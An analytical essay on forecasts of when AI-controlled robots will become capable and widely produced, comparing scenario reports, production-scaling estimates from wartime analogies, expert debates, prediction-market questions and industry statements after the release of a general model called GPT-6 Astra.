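AI 2027 endorses similar work by Forethought, a research organisation, on an "industrial explosion", in which robots and factories build more robots and factories. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill divide this explosion into three phases. AI first directs human workers, then machines build more machines without human help, and finally factories build products atom by atom. They consider the case for an economy that doubles every week and the limits that natural resources would impose.

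The phase of AI-directed labour requires people willing to follow instructions but no robots, so larger general models could increase physical output even if they never learned to control a robot arm. Machines that reproduce without help are much harder to build, because they would have to do every repair and all delicate assembly themselves. The best general model still completes only one in ten of the hardest tasks in RoboDojo-RC, and we cannot estimate from the wartime or insect comparisons how long it will take for models to complete the rest.

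### Capable software without enough robots

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, start where most other forecasts stop. They ask the reader to suppose that "robotics capabilities take a large leap forward", and then estimate how quickly factories run by ordinary human engineers could respond. Their 2025 figures are as follows:

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
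|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Extending the humanoid trend to 2031 gives about 75 million humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière distrust this figure because the trend starts from a tiny base and most buyers want them for research or marketing, not for useful work.

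They looked at wars to estimate how much a surge in demand could speed up production. The table shows how many times larger production became each year before and after each shock. The last column divides the rate after the shock by the rate before it.

| Case | Before | After | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
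| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Their range for the most comparable cases is 1.4 to 2.2, which excludes the fastest and slowest accelerations. Under that range, production of four-legged robots would double every five to eight months, and production of arms, drones and wheeled robots every 10 to 16 months. Six cases are a small sample for such a range. A robot that could replace most manual workers might attract more money than any wartime product, but companies can't order a whole economy to change course as wartime governments did.

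A new factory also takes at least six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries, although converting an existing American car plant can take as little as six months. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. The world makes about three million planetary reducers a year, and a humanoid in Denain and Rivière's design needs six, so current supply would limit production to 500,000 humanoids a year. Dexterous hands would make the shortage worse. Tesla's current Optimus design has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if other companies copied it, each robot might need three times as many reducers.

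Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, producing 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year would clearly be achievable by the end of 2030. They consider five to ten million a year plausible and think more than 15 million would require unusual luck. If production doubled every six months until it reached ten million a year, about seven million humanoids would exist by then, while billions of people do physical work. So even if software were good enough for most manual jobs in 2027, people would still do the great majority of those jobs three years later.

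AI 2027's rate of a million robots a month equals 12 million a year, two years before Denain and Rivière think even ten million humanoids plausible. But the scenario counts robots of all kinds, and companies already make nearly three million wheeled robots a month. The number is remarkable only if the robots are as capable as the scenario describes. Denain and Rivière mostly ignore robots that help build other robots, so their estimates may be too low if Forethought is right about the industrial explosion.

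Two other scenarios give robotics its own schedule. *Android Dreams* (November 2025) calls robotics "the hardest domain of AI" but sees several clear paths to general-purpose robots. It draws on conversations with researchers and its author's experience at Tesla's Optimus project and the robotics company Dyna, and predicts that robots controlled by AI models will account for half of world GDP by 2045. If their share today is one part in 100,000, which is only a guess, the ratio of robot output to all other output would have to double about every 14 months for 20 years. Humanoid production has recently grown faster than that, but the growth *Android Dreams* predicts would have to last much longer. In AI 2027, the robot economy seems to overtake the human one about 15 years sooner.

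*A 2032 Takeoff Story* predicts that household robots will enter their "Waymo-2025" phase between 2028 and 2030. Like Waymo's robotaxis in 2025, they would work well enough for paying customers but still be uncommon.

### Cotra and Lee on self-driving cars and robot bodies

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, debated when AI will become self-sufficient, a much more demanding milestone. AI would be self-sufficient if its robots, mines, power plants and chip factories could keep running and expanding after every human had died. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not reach this point within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

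Lee argues mainly from machines he has reported on. Ten years ago, he says, Waymo's software handled 99% of situations correctly, and people thought they could extrapolate to 99.99%. The timing proved very hard to predict, and Waymo still needs years to build cars and win regulatory approval. He also visited Starship, whose delivery robots are boxes on wheels that go four miles an hour. They worked well six years ago and needed no major breakthrough, yet they still aren't everywhere. He suspects that thin profits and the need for repairs and human help held them back.

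The exponents from robot studies strengthen Lee's point about Waymo. Going from 99% to 99.99% success means cutting failures a hundredfold. With the exponent of 0.68 that Lin and colleagues measured for varied places and objects in the mouse task, this takes about 900 times as much data. With Sartor and Thompson's median of 0.22, it takes more than a billion times as much. Forecasters therefore can't predict when robots will reach 99.99% without knowing which exponent applies.

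Cotra replied that companies already make thousands of humanoids a year, and that the robots' "brains", rather than their bodies, are the main reason they are not very useful. She thinks the same was true of self-driving cars. If she is right, a better model could quickly make existing robots useful, and production would then follow a predictable trend. Lee answered that the bodies are not good enough either. Human hands have far better touch and control than robot hands, and a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week would not be worth buying.

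Recent tests support both. On XDOF's two-armed robot, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded about twice as often as GPT-6 Astra had two months earlier, so control was a large part of the problem. But heat limited two of the robots in GPT-6 Astra's hardware tests, and none of the trials lasted long enough to show whether a robot could work for a year without major repairs.

Lee also expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a prototype with human-like abilities to between 100 million and a billion affordable robots. Denain and Rivière's figures suggest a somewhat shorter wait. If production reaches between 1.5 and 10 million a year by the end of 2030 and then doubles annually, the number of humanoids would reach 100 million six to nine years after the surge in demand, and a billion after nine to 12 years. These times would be about a year longer if each robot lasted only a year. The larger disagreement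 is therefore about when somebody will build a robot good enough to start the surge.

The two also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories. Cotra answered that companies will train AI on those jobs because automating them is profitable, and that more intelligent systems will work out unfamiliar tasks by trial and error. Her first answer relies on something like the robot-data claim and her second on the general-model claim, so she could be right about the date even if only one of those claims holds.

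Both forecasts cover more than robots. Cotra's ten-year forecast includes the possibility that superintelligent AI invents tiny biological machines and bypasses humanoids. Lee's 50-year forecast is compatible with very useful robots, since he expects specialised machines to do 95–99% of many jobs while people carry the parts and make the repairs. A company could profit enormously from such machines decades before AI could do without people.

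Cotra and Lee named different signs to watch over the next two or three years. Cotra would expect the robot route to take longer if general-purpose robotics stagnated, but it has improved on benchmarks. Lee is watching the number, cost and repairability of humanoids, which robot benchmarks don't measure.

### Analogies, fitted trends and revisions

The robot dates in these forecasts are based on analogy or judgement, not on a fitted robotics scaling law. *AI 2027* compares robots with wartime factories and insects, Lee compares them with cars, and *Android Dreams* relies on its author's synthesis of what researchers say. Denain and Rivière fit trends to data on how many robots are made, not on what the robots can do. *AI in 2030* uses the most suitable method, extending benchmark trends, but applies it to other fields.

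This is excusable because, when most of these forecasts appeared, the published scaling curves for robots covered short ranges and mostly single tasks. Even Xiaomi's results, among the best available, fit both a curve that keeps improving and one that never passes 90% success.

Most of these forecasts also predate GPT-6 Astra. The clearest revision since September 2026 comes from the AI Futures Project, which has revised its forecasts in both directions. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the AI 2027 scenario's pace, a figure later raised to about 75%. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a leading company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026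 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two new inputs: how much AI speeds up programmers and how much revenue it earns.

The largest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they now expect AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. Before this update, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They rely on an estimate by METR, which measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. They calculate that the speed-up from AI is therefore five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

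The revised timelines may well be right about AI research. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most forecasters had predicted slower progress than occurred over the previous 18 months. But the evidence behind these revisions concerns programming, revenue and the speed of AI research. When a scenario's robot forecast depends on when superintelligence arrives, moving that arrival five months earlier also moves production of a million robots a month from the end of 2028 to the middle of that year, even if robots have not become more reliable and factories are not being built any faster.

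## Prediction questions, expert statements and how they have fared

Prediction sites have questions specifically about robots, which most timeline models don't address directly. Some experts have also attached dates to their claims, so we can check both the forecasts and the claims against what has happened.

### What crowds expect of robots

Users of the forecasting site Metaculus estimate the chance that "a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning new tasks via video" will "be priced under $20,000 USD" before 2030. Their estimate rose from 42% in October 2025, with 70 forecasters, to 74% in July 2026, with 112 forecasters. The rise came before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

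Much of this optimism concerns the price. Forecasters pointed to Chinese mass production and to the many robots, including humanoids, that already cost less than $20,000. Learning from video is the harder condition, but the question has no minimum success rate, so a robot that copied simple tasks half the time might count, even though few households would want it. Forecasters listed uncertainty about the resolution criteria as a reason to expect the question to resolve yes.

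Metaculus also asks when "commercially available robots" will "be able to build a personal computer on their own". This is a better test of skill, because the robot has to handle several parts at once with millimetre precision. In June 2026, the median answer was 13 August 2030, but only 19 people had answered, so a few more answers could change it a lot.

Both readings predate Astra, so they can't show how much it changed forecasters' minds.

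Crowd forecasters are much more confident that robots will be able to do a household job than that many people will own a robot. AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* collects predictions from Metaculus and Manifold, a play-money prediction market. In June 2026, it listed an 84% chance that robots would fold laundry for consumers by the start of 2031, but a 40% chance that humanoids would be commonplace in the United States by then.

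Small differences between such forecasts mean little. Manifold's *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed* requires a robot that does chores "to a high level of reliability" before 2030. That sounds harder than learning from a video, as the Metaculus question requires, yet Manifold's forecast was 49% in December 2025 and Metaculus's was 42% two months earlier. The Manifold question is easier in one respect, because the robot can cost any amount, but the two sites also attract different people.

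### Two definitions of general AI

Metaculus has two questions about when somebody will announce the first general AI system. Only the stronger one includes a robot task. According to a copy of the question saved by Longterm Wiki, the system must be able to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from written instructions.

| Reading | Weaker question | Question with the robot task | Gap |
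|---|---|---|---|
| About March 2026 | 11 April 2028 | August 2032 | 52 months |
| Second half of 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | 38 months |

The first row comes from another Longterm Wiki copy and the second from Metaculus, where each question had at least 1,800 forecasters.

Slower expected progress in robotics may explain only part of the roughly three-year gap between the forecasts. The stronger question also requires the system to pass a Turing test in which the judges try hard to unmask it. Requiring several achievements also pushes the date back, even if none of them is expected to be late. If two independent achievements each have a 50% chance of happening by some date, the chance of both is 25%.

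The stronger question can't resolve until a robot has built the car, so a consistent forecaster must give the car at least a 50% chance by 8 November 2030. If success on the car and success on all the other requirements combined were independent and equally likely, each would need a chance of about 71%.

That is a forecast about capability, since one demonstration is enough. A robot that built the car in only 5% of attempts would be too unreliable to run a factory with, but it would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts.

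The gap shrank by 14 months because the forecast date for the stronger question moved 21 months earlier and the date for the weaker one moved seven months earlier. Forecasters may have become more optimistic about robots or about the Turing test, but swings of this size are also fairly normal. Around June, the Metaculus date for the weaker question was 23 June 2028, later than in March, and it then moved almost ten months earlier. The latest reading may predate Astra's release, so it is not evidence that Astra caused the change.

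### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Brooks, who doubts that robots can learn dexterity without touch data, published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has scored it every year since. Most of the predictions take the form "no earlier than" a given date. The table combines his *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* with his mid-year update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

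| What Brooks predicted in 2018 | No earlier than | His assessment in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory robot that gets around almost any US home, including steps and clutter | 2026 | No demonstration so far |
| The same robot as an expensive product | 2030 | Date "in real danger" |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 | Better suction grippers, very slow progress on hands |
| Robot in use that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | 2028 | Correct, called early |
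| Laboratory robot that carries a parcel from a van into a house | 2025 | No demonstration so far |
| The same robot in use | 2028 | Correct, called early |

This is a good record, but the scoring favours pessimists. A "no earlier than" prediction is correct whether the event happens a year after the given date, 50 years after it or never. Anyone who wrote "no earlier than 2028" beside every task a robot couldn't do in 2018 would have scored well too. Brooks himself says that he was a little too optimistic overall, and that parcel delivery will take a lot longer than the ten years he allowed.

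He judged the two 2028 predictions 18 months early because he had seen no real progress in at least eight of the ten years. The same reasoning would have failed badly on RoboDojo, where GPT-5.5 hardly ever succeeded and GPT-6 Astra then overtook the specialised policies. His conclusion is still probably right, because both predictions concern robots in regular use. A company would have to develop, test and sell a machine that can lift a frail person out of bed before 2028.

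Brooks warns against confusing the speed of research with the speed of deployment. Waymo's cars could carry passengers without a driver in five major US cities in 2025, and Brooks expects the company to reach ten in 2026. In 2018 he predicted that driverless taxis would not serve 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. If he is right about 2026, they would have to expand fivefold in 2027 to prove that prediction wrong.

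Brooks's newest robotics prediction is that deployable dexterity "will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". It concerns capability more directly, but it will be hard to score because he says dexterity may improve markedly and still be pathetic, and he gives no task or success rate for judging it.

### Promises about humanoids

Brooks also quotes the head of a humanoid company who said that humanoids would be in 10% of US households by 2030, which would take about 13 million robots. If production kept doubling every six months, the recent pace according to Denain and Rivière, the world would have made about 5.5 million by the end of 2029. That would be enough for only about 4% of US households, even if every robot went to one and none broke. If "by 2030" means the end of that year, the total would be about 22 million, and 60% of them would have to be in American homes.

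Some people in the industry are more cautious. Brooks cites a *Wall Street Journal* article from December 2025 in which Kaan Dogrusoz, the head of Weave Robotics, compared today's humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed handheld computer.

Crowd forecasters have also been somewhat sceptical of promises. The Metaculus question *Will Tesla be able to mass produce humanoid robots* is about whether Tesla will make 1,000 identical humanoids before 2028. The robots must be able to walk, pick things up and carry them under AI control, so the forecast depends on capability as well as production. Metaculus reported a forecast of 33% in October 2024, up 15 points in a week. It fell to 10% by June 2025 and was back at 18% that October.

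By contrast, Metaculus' *Will China be able to mass produce humanoid robots* (2024) stood at 95% in September 2025, with a year-end deadline. Denain and Rivière's estimate of 16,000 humanoids worldwide is consistent with that forecast. Forecasters apparently distinguished robots that companies were already shipping from those that a company had promised.

A more modest prediction from early 2026 was that researchers would test scaling laws for VLAs during the year. This has come true, with Robbyant, Xiaomi and the ScaleVLA researchers all running such tests. The prediction did not cover what the tests would find.

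When recent forecasts have been wrong, they have mostly underestimated capability and overestimated deployment. Todd found that superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated the last 18 months of AI progress the most. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. His comparison covers AI in general. Applying the same small correction to robotics company leaders' forecasts is risky because their promises often depend on factories, safety rules and customers.

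### OpenAI moves its robotics researchers

*Fortune* reported on 13 November 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its robotics team (Shao, 2026). OpenAI confirmed that its robotics researchers now belong to the main research team under Mark Chen, while the applied robotics and hardware staff report to the company's president, Greg Brockman. An OpenAI employee has disputed the word "disbanded", and the company says it wants to speed up its robotics work.

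OpenAI told *Fortune* that at the start of the year its researchers had expected progress in robotics to come from video models such as Sora, which learn something about physics to make realistic videos. Then it turned out that general models such as GPT-6 Astra could control robots directly. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, takes the move as a sign that OpenAI sees robotics as "no longer a special problem".

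This is good evidence of what OpenAI believes, but much weaker evidence that the company is right. OpenAI has changed course before, closing its first robotics team in 2020 and building a new one in 2024. According to The Robot Report, co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said the first team had hoped to go very far with reinforcement learning and data that robots generated themselves, but some components were missing. He thought that work might resume once video models were powerful enough. Better models did revive the company's interest, but the one that changed its plans was not a video model.

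Financial pressure may also have influenced the decision. Shao reports that OpenAI lost $10.9 billion on its operations in the latest quarter and is preparing for a possible stock market listing in early 2027. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already told staff to abandon "side quests", and the company has since dropped Sora. A company under this pressure might merge a small team into a larger one regardless of its views on robotics.

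The move also does not show that OpenAI considers robot data unnecessary. According to 凤凰网科技's *刚开出330万元年薪抢人，OpenAI突然撤销机器人团队，行业要变天了！* (2026), OpenAI had about 100 people in San Francisco at the start of the year, working in three shifts to record robot arms doing tasks such as folding clothes. It was also planning a second laboratory, and it has not said what will happen to either site. Moving the researchers and their recordings into work on the main model would make sense if robot data were valuable. It would be much stronger evidence for the general-model claim if OpenAI closed the laboratory and still improved at robotics.

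Altman wants to show a humanoid robot in public in 2027, which at least gives people a date to check.

### Statements since Astra

Wang Xingxing, the founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, said on 12 October that his biggest mistake in more than ten years was not believing in AI enough. Unitree had connected Astra to its robots, and they did better than he had expected. Later that month he showed one of the robots painting a picture, changing colours and washing its own brush, and said that nobody had trained the model for this.

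徐 (2026) reports in *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* that Wang shortened his timetable for general-purpose robots from two or three years in August to one or two in October. Wang thinks a robot may be able to tidy a room on request by the end of 2026 or in 2027. He also said GPT-7, which he expects next year, might solve all of robot control.

The room-tidying prediction is the most useful of these because people can check it, though they would first have to decide how many rooms the robot must tidy and how often it may fail. To score the GPT-7 prediction, they would have to agree on what counts as solving the problem. Wang also has a commercial interest in that prediction, because Unitree mainly sells robot bodies, and a general model that could control them would make them more valuable.

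Wang was more cautious on 5 November, saying that the best models understand and plan well but that jobs such as plugging parts together still tend to fail in the last few millimetres. Unitree has also trained its own specialised model on about 2,500 hours of data from physical robots, so it is not relying entirely on GPT-7.

Others in robotics disagree about how much time specialised companies have left. 徐 quotes Zhu Zheng, a co-founder of the robot-model company GigaAI, as saying that language-model companies may absorb these companies' business within only one or two years. Jia Peng, another company founder, thinks general models need three to five years before they do productive physical work. In an informal poll of more than 100 researchers at IROS, a robotics conference held soon after Astra's release, about a third thought robotics research was over, while the largest group regarded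 large models as a useful tool.

Experts have sometimes been more optimistic than later results justified. Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at Nvidia, wrote that switching his laboratory's robot software to Astra brought all its benchmarks to about 99% overnight. In a later study, Nvidia reported 74.8% on RoboLab-120. The figures come from different tests, so both can be correct, but a reader who saw only the first would badly overestimate what Astra can do.

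### The factory-data objection

According to O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains*, MIT roboticist Russ Tedrake objects that companies with robots in factories collect physical data specific to each site, which general datasets can't reproduce. O’Shei adds that a factory can't safely depend on its connection to a distant data centre.

凤凰网科技 reports that Nvidia's new specialised model, GR00T 2, succeeded 40% of the time on 50 tasks for which it had no training on the robot in question. After five demonstrations of each task, less than three minutes of data, it succeeded 95% of the time. The large gain from local data supports Tedrake, but a newcomer could record that much data in a morning, which weakens his point.

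Tedrake's objection is stronger for data that only long use can provide. Three minutes of demonstrations won't include a worn gripper, a bad batch of parts or a fault that appears once a month. A company that has run robots in a factory for years may have recordings of all three. Those recordings would give it an advantage over a competitor using a general model, but also over one using a specialised model that has never been used there.

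### Who is still paying for specialised models

Google DeepMind is combining both kinds of model. One model follows the production process and judges progress, while another, trained on robot movements, controls the arms and hands. In November the company reported 96% success at sorting parts with a humanoid in Mercedes factories. Nvidia has used reinforcement learning on physical robots to train them to plug in cables and chargers, with success rates of 94% and 96%. Astra failed all 11 of its physical plug trials, so there is still a practical reason to pay for specialised training.

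Investors have continued to fund robotics. OpenAI Robotics ended as a separate team 166 days after Altman announced it, according to *OpenAI撤销机器人团队* (宋, 2026). In that time, the German robot maker NEURA announced funding of up to $1.4 billion, and Figure arranged to use as many as 100,000 chips to train its models.

These sums show what companies and their investors believed when they signed. Figure has no general model to fall back on, so it would probably continue even if its managers had doubts. The AI company DeepSeek's investment of about 141 million yuan in Unitree's stock market listing is harder to interpret. A company might buy shares in a robot maker because it expects specialised models to win, or because it expects its own general models to need robot bodies.
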